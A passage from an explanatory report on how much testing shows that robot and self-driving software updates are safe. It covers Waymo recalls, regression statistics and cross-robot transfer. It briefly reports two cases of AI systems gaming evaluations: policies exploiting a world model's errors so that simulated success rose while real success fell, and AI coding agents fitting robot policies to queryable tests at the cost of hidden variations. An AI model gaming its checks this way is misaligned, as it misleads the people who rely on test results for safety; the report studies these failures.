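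To work this out, an investigator needs to know which software each car was running. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to give the version for every incident, in enough detail to capture both software and hardware updates. It also covers every relevant design change since March 2020 and the rules by which the car or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus.

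Five of the district's 19 violations are weak evidence against the fix because they happened before the rollout finished. The district complained that they came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said that software updates were in place. But the rollout finished on November 17, and all five happened by November 14, when some cars may still have been running the faulty release. A violation on December 1 is stronger evidence, since every affected car had the new software by then. The district told FOX Business that the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car went past (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). Even so, one violation after a fix doesn't show whether the old defect survived or something else went wrong.

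The best-documented incident after the fix had a different immediate trigger. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus coming the other way, with its red lights on and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

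In the recalled defect, the software determined that the car was in the way. In this incident, the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer, so the November fix could have worked as intended without preventing what happened. A safety case for such a fleet therefore has to cover the remote staff as well as the software, including what the staff can see, how the question is worded and how long they have to reply. A fix that makes cars more likely to wait might also send more questions to those staff, though there is no public evidence that this one did.

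The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause for this incident or the related ones in Austin. It opened the investigation in January 2026, when the work was likely to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean finishing in early 2027.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. In Austin's count as of late January, however, 19 of 23 violations came before the rollout ended. NHTSA must be counting later incidents or incidents elsewhere, or leaving out some of the early ones.

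Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time. The record also reflects any other software changes Waymo made after November 2025, so it can't show that the original hotfix worked.

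### A weakness that no single update explains

The evidence doesn't support blaming a second recall in 2026 on another bad update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It covers 3,871 vehicles with equipment dating from March 2022 to May 2026, and Waymo doesn't attribute the problem to any one release. The company says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

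In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25.

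This response was more cautious than the one in Austin, where the cars kept driving at school-bus times, but more incidents followed. In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, noting that the new incidents came after corrective actions for the earlier ones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

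The two recalls call for different tests of an update. A comparison with the July 2025 software could in principle have exposed the school-bus fault, because cars running the older software didn't show that behaviour. If the weakness around construction zones was present in release after release, as the recall's date range suggests, each new version could have matched the last and still driven between the cones. California will lift its ban only when Waymo supplies evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and showing that the next release is no worse than the present one wouldn't provide that evidence.

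## How much testing shows that a new version is no worse?

A maker who updates a robot's policy often only wants to show that the robot hasn't become worse. A few hundred trials can be enough to rule out a large loss of skill. Claims about rare accidents take tens of thousands of trials or hundreds of thousands of working hours, and a maker who updates every month may never gather that much evidence.

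### Evidence that updates make robots worse

The clearest measurements come from *CIDER* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a team at AgiBot, whose robots made up the 16-robot fleet described earlier. The team taught one policy six tasks in turn on a real robot, including plugging in a connector, hanging a packaged toothbrush on a hook and closing a phone box. After each new task, they retested every task so far, with 100 trials per task. Under plain fine-tuning, average success was 100% after the first task, 50% after the second, 33.3% after the third and 16.7% after the sixth. You'd expect these averages if the policy always succeeded at the newest task and always failed at the earlier ones.

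Replay, which mixes old data into the new training, protected most skills in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. It did little to help in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the final average was only 26.2%. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from rewards for its own attempts, so a safeguard that works for one kind of training may fail for another.

Their own method freezes a copy of the old version and trains the new one to match the copy's actions in stored situations from earlier tasks. It kept all six tasks at 100%, and its final averages in two other task orders were 96.2% and 98.4%. But the protection depended on the formula used to measure the mismatch between the two versions' actions. In a two-task test with another formula, the policy scored 100% on the new task and 17% on the old one, so testing only the new task would not have revealed the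 problem.

The choice of training data can matter just as much. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), researchers trained two expert policies by different methods until each succeeded every time. They collected 200 successful demonstrations from each expert and fine-tuned the same base policy on each set separately. One retrained policy picked up a cube in all 30 trials, and the other in 16 of 30. The weaker policy often pushed the cube into a corner where the gripper got stuck, which its training data didn't cover. Both policies inserted a peg in all 30 trials, so a test with only the peg would have shown no difference.

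Luck in the trials can't plausibly explain a gap of 30 to 16, although a second training run on the same data might have produced a different result. The gap matters for updates because makers often retrain on their fleets' successful attempts, and a high success rate among the robots that collect the data is weak evidence of what the next version will learn from it.

Some reported differences between versions may be due to chance. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, gave a policy that folds shorts three more rounds of training, using only a success-or-failure signal at the end of each attempt. Its score on crumpled shorts fell from 4 out of 12 to 2 out of 12. They argue that one signal at the end can't show which part of a three-minute flattening went wrong, so the training reinforced flawed attempts. This is plausible, but the counts don't establish a decline. By Fisher's exact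 test, a standard method for small counts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 64% of the time. Training with a more detailed reward signal raised the score from 4 to 8, but equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time, so the counts don't establish an improvement either.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies inside a world model that predicts video, which raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. When training went on too long, however, some policies learned to exploit the world model's errors, so their success appeared to rise in the model while it fell on the real robot. The researchers observed this fall but give no figure for it, and they recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training.

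Luo and colleagues note that none of the four studies makes clear who or what judged the final trials, or whether that judge was independent of the training. I still count the first two as strong evidence that an update can ruin a skill, because the differences are so large. It is unknown how often commercial updates do this.

### An average can hide a loss

In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a loop that finds a robot's failures, reconstructs the scenes in simulation and trains the policy on them. They ran it twice on a policy with two tasks, and each time the policy improved on one task but did worse on the other. The table compares those updates with the one from Chen and colleagues.

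| Update | Gained | Lost | Average of the tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, first cycle | Fruit into basket: 65% to 100% | Cup onto coaster: 60% to 50% | 62.5% to 75% |
| Yu and colleagues, second cycle | Cup onto coaster: 50% to 90% | Fruit into basket: 100% to 95% | 75% to 92.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, end-of-attempt signal | Wiping a whiteboard: 50% to 55% | Folding crumpled shorts: 33% to 17% | 47% to 43%, including flat shorts, which stayed at 58% |

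At the study's usual 20 trials per task, the fall from 60% to 50% is two fewer successes, which may be chance. But if the drop was real, a customer who used the robot mainly for cups would have had a worse robot until the second cycle, and the final average of 92.5% does not show this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns about such temporary losses.

The loss can also be much bigger than the gain. *Dream to Remember* (2026) reports results for a method that tunes a policy for one task at a time. Across five such tasks, the tuned policies lost 36 to 53 percentage points of their earlier success, compared with the untuned original. Rehearsing old tasks during tuning cut the loss to between 10 and 22 points.

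A maker can learn more by running both versions on the same scenes. Yu and colleagues fixed the starting positions in advance and reused them for every method, and the person who scored the videos didn't know which method had produced them. Suppose the hospital robot's maker does this with 500 scenes, and version 8 succeeds in 20 where version 7 failed but fails in 10 where version 7 succeeded. The success rate rises by two percentage points, but the safety engineer still needs to examine the ten new failures, because successes in other scenes don't offset an injury such as one from a carton dropped on a nurse's foot.

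### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The packing robot's 1,000 trials with a dummy hand, all without a failure, are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. A perfect score in 100 trials like those of Li and colleagues is compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

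Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At four minutes each, which was the time limit for the crumpled shorts, one robot would need 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour days. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

Staging the dangerous situation reduces the number of trials needed. The dummy-hand trials measure failures per hand in the box, and most boxes have no hand in them. If a packer reaches in once in every 1,000 boxes (an invented figure), a bound of 3 failures in 1,000 hands becomes 3 in a million boxes. The maker can only make this conversion if it knows how often people reach in, which may change if an update alters the robot's rhythm.

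The same rule applies to injuries per hour of service. A claim of less than one injury per 100,000 hours needs about 300,000 injury-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day takes 37.5 days to reach that total, and a fleet of 50 takes more than two years. If the maker updates every 30 days, even the large fleet runs each version for only 240,000 hours, enough for a claim of less than one injury per 80,000 hours. The hospital robot's 4,000 hours support a claim of less than one per 1,300 hours.

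Waymo can compare predicted collisions between releases partly because its cars drive about two million miles a week, which few robot makers could match. Testing in the field also exposes the people around the robot to the risk being measured. If the true rate is one injury per 100,000 hours, a maker should expect three injuries in 300,000 hours.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

Suppose the old version succeeds 95% of the time and the new one 90%. To detect the drop, the maker needs this many trials of each version:

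$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2} \approx 435$$

Here $p_0 = 0.95$ and $p_1 = 0.90$ are the two success rates and $\bar p = 0.925$ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size (the test's power). Raising the power to 95% takes about 720 trials per version. The size of the drop matters far more, because it is squared in the formula. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% with 80% power takes about 8,200 trials per version.

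Robot studies often run around 20 trials. If the old version succeeds in all 20, the new one has to fail five of its 20 before the difference is significant at the 5% level under Fisher's test. With four failures, a success rate of 80%, the difference would not be significant.

A non-significant result isn't evidence that the new version is no worse, since a test with too few trials nearly always gives one. The maker has to choose a margin $\delta$, the largest loss it would accept, and show that the real loss is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If both versions in fact have the same success rate $p$, each needs about

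$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.842)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

trials. At a success rate of 95%, that is about 300 for a margin of five points, 1,900 for two points and 7,500 for one.

Setting the margin takes a judgement about safety that no formula can supply. A margin of five points might be fine for folding shorts but far too large for keeping clear of hands. The choice of which version to compare with also matters. *Dream to Remember* distinguishes a policy's change from the original version from its loss since it learned each task, and a similar distinction applies to a chain of updates. If each update may be two points worse than the last, ten updates can lower performance by 20 points without failing a test. Comparing each new version with the one in the safety case prevents this.

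A robot with many tasks needs much more testing than these figures suggest. If a robot has 20 tasks, and the test for each passes a harmless update 80% of the time, the update will pass all 20 tests only about 1% of the time, assuming the results are independent. To give it a 95% chance of passing them all, at a margin of five points, the maker needs about 860 trials per task, or about 17,000 per version.

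All these numbers assume independent trials, and Luo and colleagues warn that trials with shared scenes or resets often aren't independent. If a technician runs ten trials after each setup of the table, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the number of trials needed rises from 435 to about 1,200. Field hours aren't fully independent either, because a thousand robots with identical weights may all mishandle a supplier's new saline carton in the week it arrives.

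### Stopping a test early

The most direct way to reduce testing is to stop as soon as the answer is clear. An engineer can't do this with an ordinary significance test, because each look at the results is another chance for luck to produce a false result. If the two versions are equally good and the engineer checks at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of wrongly finding a difference at least once is about 14%.

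Sequential tests allow for the repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one for robot policies called STEP. It works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false conclusions.
2. The method divides all the possible running scores into those that justify stopping and those that don't. It keeps the error rate below the chosen limit whatever the true success rates are.
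3. The evaluator runs one trial of each version, updates the two success counts and checks whether to stop.
4. If the maximum arrives without a clear answer, the test gives no verdict.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, with the largest reductions on the hardest comparisons. Luo and colleagues describe a related method, AnyRank, that gives more trials to policies that are hard to tell apart and needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous ranking methods.

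STEP assumes that each trial is an independent draw from one fixed set of conditions, so new lighting or a worn gripper halfway through would undermine the result. It is also designed to show which version is better, which doesn't quite fit a safety update. The maker of the hospital's robot wants version 8 to handle ordinary cartons exactly as well as version 7 did. If it does, STEP will usually run to the maximum number of trials without reaching a conclusion. A sequential test with a margin would suit this case better.

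### Accepting only what clears a threshold

Another approach rejects an update unless testing shows that it performs well enough. High Confidence Policy Improvement, a reinforcement learning method, calculates a lower confidence bound on the new version's performance and accepts the version only if the bound exceeds a threshold, such as the old version's score. Suppose the threshold is 90%. A version that succeeds in 95 of 100 trials has a 95% lower bound of 89.8%, so the maker keeps the old one. With 190 successes in 200 trials, the bound is nearly 92%, so the maker accepts the update.

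In its original form, the method reuses recordings of the old version instead of running the new one. It gives each recorded run a weight, which is the probability of the run's actions under the new version divided by their probability under the old one. Runs that are more likely under the new version than under the old one therefore count for more. This assumes that the old version sometimes did what the new one will do, and that the engineer can calculate both probabilities.

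These assumptions are hard to meet in long robot tasks, because a run's weight is a product over all its decisions. If the new version is 10% more likely to choose each of 50 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of 117, and if it is 10% less likely, the weight is 0.005. A few runs then dominate the estimate, and the lower bound is too loose to be useful. The probabilities are also hard to calculate for policies that generate movements from noise. For most robots, applying this rule in practice therefore means running fresh trials of the new version.

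A strict threshold can reject updates that are improvements. Luo and colleagues cite a simulated system that cut wrongly accepted updates to 0.001 per run. Its makers measured the outcome in only one series of versions. In that series, the versions the system chose succeeded in about 50% to 54% of new trials, while the last version would have succeeded in 60%. A maker may accept lower performance when the claim is about injuries, but a rule that blocks improvements can also keep a more dangerous old version in service.

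The guarantee covers one candidate tested once. If a maker tries 20 candidates that all fall just short of the threshold, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers who reuse the same test scenes also gradually fit the policy to them. In a simulated benchmark that Luo and colleagues describe, AI coding agents improved robot policies on the tests they could query but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden variations.

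Zhou and colleagues therefore want a final test that the training process can't read, train on or change. When the robot takes on new tasks, they would either retest the older versions or compare versions on a fixed subset of the test.

### Counting the old version's record

The maker of the hospital's robot has a lot of evidence about version 7, and it seems wasteful to ignore it when testing version 8. Bayesian statistics can combine earlier evidence with new trials, but the result depends on the prior, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers specify only part of the prior and make the least favourable assumption about the rest.

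Suppose the target is a failure rate $b$ of 1 in 10,000. Before testing version 8, the engineers are 90% sure that its rate is no higher than $\epsilon$, 1 in 100,000. The least favourable case that fits this belief puts the 90% exactly at $\epsilon$ and the other 10% just above the target, where a bad version is hardest to expose. After $n$ clean trials, their confidence that version 8 meets the target is at least

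$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the 90%. This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean trials, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the engineers start only 50% sure, they need about 33,000, so a weak prior saves nothing.

The result then depends on how the engineers justify the 90%. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000 at that confidence from trials alone, version 7 would need about 230,000 runs without a failure. The engineers would also have to argue that retraining didn't change the failure rate, and any doubt about that lowers the 90%. That argument may be fairly strong if the update changes one adapter that the robot uses for a single task, but it's hard to see what would justify it after a change of base model. The engineers also have to set the figure before they see the test results, or they could choose whatever number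 makes the update pass.

### Simulated and recorded trials

A maker can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, but their value depends on how well they predict real ones. Yin and colleagues tested 18 policies with 20 real trials and 50 simulated trials each, using a world model trained on 30 hours of a robot's unsupervised play with objects. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. World models trained on human demonstrations did worse, and often showed the robot succeeding when it had really failed. In a safety case, that error makes a faulty version look sound.

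A correlation of 0.88 is high, but the team deliberately chose policies with a wide range of success rates. Telling a good policy from a poor one is much easier than telling a 95% success rate from a 90% one, and updates usually require the harder comparison.

Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between simulated and real success rates across 24 versions trained on eight tasks, with 20 real and 100 simulated trials for each. However, one version hung a cup on a rack in 80% of real trials and only 20% of simulated ones. Each task had three versions trained on increasing amounts of data, so the results also show how well the simulator tracks updates. In 14 of the 16 steps from one version to the next, simulated and real success moved in the same direction, and in another the real rate didn't change. In the remaining step, for stacking bowls, real success rose from 50% to 80% while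 simulated success fell from 78% to 51%, so a maker relying on the simulator would have rejected a much better version.

Real trials can correct a simulator's bias. The maker runs $N$ simulated trials, repeats $n$ of the same scenes on the real robot and adds the average difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

Here $s$ is a simulated result and $r$ a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose 10,000 simulated trials give a 96% success rate. Of 200 scenes run both in simulation and in reality, eight succeed only in simulation and two succeed only in reality, so the corrected estimate is 93%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 260 real trials without a simulator, so the 10,000 simulated trials add only as much precision as about 60 more real ones. If only two scenes had disagreed, both succeeding in simulation and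 failing in reality, the estimate would have been about as precise as one from 900 real trials. The gain depends on whether the simulator gets individual scenes right, which a correlation between average success rates doesn't show.

The correction applies to one version at a time. A policy trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as some of Yin and colleagues' policies did, so a correction measured with version 7 can be too small for version 8. A maker should at least use different simulators for training and the final test.

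Comparing the old and new versions on recorded inputs is an even cheaper check. *RIFAR* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the old version, gives both versions identical stored inputs from past tasks and measures how far their actions differ. The method uses these differences to decide what the new version should practise, but a maker could also use them to choose which real tests to run first. A large difference isn't necessarily a fault, since there are many good ways to pick up a carton. A recording also can't show what would have happened next if the robot had moved differently.

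Simulation is more limited for rare accidents, because if the simulator leaves out some way of hurting people, only the real trials provide evidence about it. Even 200 real trials without an accident are consistent with an accident rate of up to 1.5%. Yu and colleagues haven't validated their system on soft objects, moving scenes or mobile robots, and a robot that wheels bags of saline past nurses involves all three.

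## Does good performance on one robot body predict it on another?

Suppose the packing robot's maker releases a second robot with five-fingered hands and installs version 13 of the policy on both. On the old robot, version 13 packs a box correctly in 95% of trials. The maker wants to know what success rate to expect on the new robot before paying for hundreds more trials.

Robotics papers use the word "transfer" for several different claims, and only the last of these would help the maker:

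- Shared weights: one version of a policy can control several bodies.
- Shared training data: recordings from one body improve performance on another.
- Prediction: an engineer can work out the success rate on one body, at least roughly, from the rate on another.

The same weights can run on two robot bodies, and data from one can improve performance on the other, even if performance on one doesn't predict performance on the other. If recordings from the old robot raise the new robot's success rate from 30% to 60%, the weights run on both bodies and the data helped. But a maker who had assumed 95% for the new robot would be wrong by 35 points.

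### One version on three robots

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, provides strong evidence that one set of policy weights can control different robot bodies. The same version of the policy controlled ALOHA (a two-armed tabletop robot), a pair of Franka arms and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, with no extra training for any of them. The team's earlier On-Device model needed a separate version for each body.

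The team credits a new model design and a training recipe called "motion transfer". Two robots can close the same drawer with very different joint movements, so one robot's recordings can't be used directly on the other. Motion transfer aligns the data from different bodies and extracts what the movements have in common. The team's overview gives little further detail.

To separate the effects of other robots' data and motion transfer, the team compared three ways of training: on one robot's data, on all the robots' data, and on all the data with motion transfer. They tested each robot on tasks that only another robot's training data covered. They alternated between the policies at the same workstation so that a change in conditions would affect all the policies.

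Policies trained on a single robot did poorly. With the full recipe, ALOHA performed tasks recorded only on the Franka arms, the Franka arms performed tasks recorded only on ALOHA, and the humanoid performed tasks recorded only on ALOHA. But the size of each ingredient's contribution depended on the robot:

| Robot | Its own training data | Effect of other robots' data | Effect of motion transfer |
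|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large amount | Small | Clear gain |
| Franka arms | Moderate amount | Gain | Further gain |
| Apollo | Scarce | Largest gain of the three | Less pronounced |

An update to a shared policy often changes the data or the training recipe, and results from one robot can mislead a team about how such a change affects others. A team that tested only on ALOHA would have concluded that motion transfer was valuable and that other robots' data did little, while testing only on Apollo would have led it to nearly the opposite conclusion.

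The team suggests that motion transfer helped Apollo less because a humanoid is so unlike the other robots. But Apollo also had the least data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A score can also fail to predict how well the same robot performs in slightly different conditions. Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives average progress scores, which include partial credit for unfinished tasks. The policy scored 0.83 out of 1 on familiar tasks, 0.81 when the scene looked different and 0.76 when the instruction was worded differently. When it had to adapt its movements, for example to an object of a new shape, it scored 0.54. The page doesn't name the robot, but it compares the same models that the team tested on ALOHA. A new body also requires different movements, so the 0.54 is probably more relevant to a change of body than the 0.83.

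### Eleven results with no task in common

Google DeepMind's next generation, Gemini Robotics 2, also ran one version on several bodies. These were the Apollo 2 humanoid with either of two kinds of hand, and Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with two-finger grippers. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates from the company's charts:

| Body | Task | Success rate |
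|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |
| | Gather a set of tools | 78.9% |
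| | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

None of these tasks was tested on two bodies, so the table can't show whether success on one body predicts success on another. The average success rate is 63% with the Inspire hands, 49% with the SharpaWave hands and 81% with the gripper. humanoid.guide takes such differences as a sign that grippers are reliable and five-fingered hands are still fragile. But the SharpaWave hands were also tested on some of the most awkward tasks, such as tying a rubbish bag, and a two-finger gripper might do even worse at that.

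The two light-bulb results are more informative, because the body and the object are the same in both. The robot's success rate was 56 points higher for unscrewing a bulb than for screwing one in, while the average success rates of the three bodies differed by at most 32 points. A single success rate for a robot therefore means little without the list of tasks it covers.

The samples may also be small. All five SharpaWave figures are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 trials per task. In that case, the 36% would be nine successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 55%.

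The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google is working with more than 100 trusted testers and wants to build an intelligence layer that every robot can use. But in the post announcing the model, Parada described moving a learned skill from one body to another as still extremely difficult.

### How much data from the new body matters

The smaller On-Device 2 model is a better test of what happens on an unfamiliar robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for two bodies that the model met only during fine-tuning. One was SO101, a small low-cost arm, and the other was a two-armed robot from Dexmate. The table shows how success changed as the team added hours of data for each task:

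| Body | On-Device 1, least to most data | On-Device 2, least to most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

On-Device 2 learned much faster than its predecessor. Its earlier training on other robots presumably helped, although the comparison doesn't isolate that from other differences between the models.

Even so, predicting its success on SO101 from its record on familiar robots would probably have given a far too optimistic estimate at first. Most of the eventual success came only after fine-tuning on more data from the new body, and that fine-tuning also produced a new version of the policy.

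The two models did keep the same order on both bodies. With the most data, On-Device 2 beat On-Device 1 by 47 percentage points on SO101 and 42 on Dexmate. It may be easier to predict which version will be better on a new body than to predict its success rate. But these models are a generation apart, and a routine update that gains two points on one robot could easily lose two on another. The samples again look small, since the percentages would fit 15 trials per result on SO101 and 45 on Dexmate.

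### A 96% success rate in two factories

Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, has the most impressive result so far. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids sorted metal brackets on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took the brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

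Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models lost very little performance when they moved into the factory. This is good evidence that a result can carry over from one place to another, but the robot and the job stayed the same.

Franka Duo achieved 78.9% when gathering tools, a similar sort of job, but the 17-point gap between that and the humanoid's 96% doesn't show that the humanoid is better at it. The model generation, body, objects and site all differ, and the Apollo models had a few weeks of extra training. Any of these could account for the gap.

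Google DeepMind also reports that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the type of task. This range can't apply to every task in the July table, because a 92% success rate can't rise by 30%. A customer can't use the range to work out a particular robot's success rate at a particular job.

Specialisation also makes the comparison harder. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, Parada says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of abilities. If a maker tunes one version to handle brackets and another for general use, a result from one is weak evidence about the other, even on the same robot.

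Infobae reports that the model was also trained on 5,000 hours of manipulation data with a sense of touch common to several robots. This is meant to let one robot apply what another has learned to tasks the first has never faced. The shared data may improve performance on every body, but the maker can't tell from the data by how much.

### Do similar robots perform alike?

*Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026) finds little support in its tests for the argument that a new robot's close resemblance to the old one can justify the missing trials.

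The work is a preprint without peer review, and its eleven case studies come from a single research programme, mostly in simulation. It also contains at least one error or unexplained step, since it reports a gap of 0.383 that doesn't follow from the two correlations it compares. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but the cases mainly show how a transfer claim can go wrong, and most of those arguments don't depend on them.

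One study tried to predict how much a policy would gain on a target body from earlier training on another body. Across 42 pairs of bodies, a predictor based on the differences between the two had a rank correlation of 0.283 with the real gains, while one that used only the target body's features reached 0.579. Using similarity between the bodies gave no detectable benefit, but the data can't establish that the first predictor was worse, because many pairs shared a target body.

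Another result suggests why. Across 29 simulated bodies, success averaged 0.354 after transfer and 0.346 after training from scratch on the new body, and it depended almost entirely on how hard that body was to train. The two averages may not be so close for Google DeepMind's robots, which gained far more from each other's data, perhaps because their models are much larger and train on far more data.

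The preprint also cites AnyBody, another group's benchmark, in which policies failed on unfamiliar bodies and similarity to the training bodies didn't help.

The researchers tried to forecast how much data each of 14 simulated arms would need, and found a few demonstrations on the new arm more useful than a description of its fixed features. Forecasts based on the demonstrations had margins of error about 40% narrower, on a logarithmic scale, than those from guessing the same amount for every arm. Forecasts based on fixed features had wider margins than the constant guess. For the packing robot's maker, this suggests that a short pilot on the new model is a better starting point than a comparison of specification sheets.

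### Explanations that have little to do with the body

Two robots often differ in their surroundings as well as their bodies. The preprint's clearest example uses a probe, a small program for recovering a fact from the numbers inside a policy's network. The probe always identified which of five robots was in use when applied to a published vision-language-action model. This seemed to show that the model represented the robot's body.

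The researchers then gave the same kind of probe only the camera images, shrunk to eight by eight pixels, and it again identified every robot. The recordings came from different laboratories with different cameras and backgrounds, so the probe could succeed by recognising the room.

A policy could take the same shortcut. If every recording of five-fingered hands shows a grey bench, the policy may learn to associate that style of movement with the bench, and then move badly when the same robot stands at a white one. The preprint doesn't show that any policy does this. But if each robot stays in its own laboratory during testing, nobody can tell whether the body or the room caused a difference in success between robots.

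A maker might instead claim that its policy represents only the task and ignores the body, so results should carry over. That claim needs a demanding test, because a simple one can miss information about the body. In one experiment with three bodies, a simple linear probe identified the body correctly 39.6% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from chance, while a stronger probe applied to the same representations was correct 98.3% of the time.

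A predictor that used detailed body features reached a correlation of 0.762 with the benefit of transfer, while a single yes-or-no fact, whether the robot was an arm, reached 0.834. The detailed features apparently did little more than separate arms from other robots, and that distinction doesn't help a maker choose between two arms.

The amount of data is another common confound. When the researchers kept the total number of recordings fixed and spread them over more bodies, performance never improved, and it fell further behind as the total grew from 30 to 120 recordings. In Google DeepMind's ablation, adding other robots' data also increased the total, so some of the gain may have come from simply having more data. This confound doesn't affect the motion transfer result, because the policies with and without motion transfer both trained on data from all the robots.

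Many trials on a few robots can look like more evidence than they are. The preprint describes an analysis that treated three training runs for each pair of bodies as three separate pairs. On a walking task, this turned 12 pairs into 36 data points and produced a clear effect, which disappeared when the researchers grouped the runs correctly.

The strength of the evidence for a claim about robots in general depends on how many bodies were tested. If a method had no consistent effect, and each robot were equally likely to improve or get worse, all three robots in a study would still improve one time in eight. With five robots, all would improve one time in 32. Running a thousand more trials on the same three robots wouldn't change the one-in-eight chance.

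### An experiment that would measure prediction

A direct test would run the same version on the same tasks across many bodies. The success rate $p_{bk}$ of body $b$ at task $k$ could then be split into parts:

$$\ln\frac{p_{bk}}{1-p_{bk}} = \mu + \beta_b + \tau_k + \gamma_{bk}$$

The left side converts a percentage to a scale with no upper or lower limit, so the effects can be added together. On the right, $\mu$ is an overall average, $\beta_b$ is how well the body does in general, and $\tau_k$ is how easy the task is. The last term, $\gamma_{bk}$, covers anything specific to that body on that task, such as a thumb that blocks the camera when the robot folds a flap.

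How well one body's performance predicts another's depends on the size of $\gamma_{bk}$. Suppose the old packing robot places items correctly in 95% of trials and closes flaps in 80%, and the new robot places items correctly in 90%. If $\gamma_{bk}$ is close to zero, the formula predicts that the new robot will close flaps in about 65% of trials. If the measured rate is 30%, the difficulty comes from that particular combination of body and task, and testing the old robot could not have revealed it.

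The experiment could work like this:

1. Choose tasks that every body is physically able to do, and apply the same definition of success to all of them.
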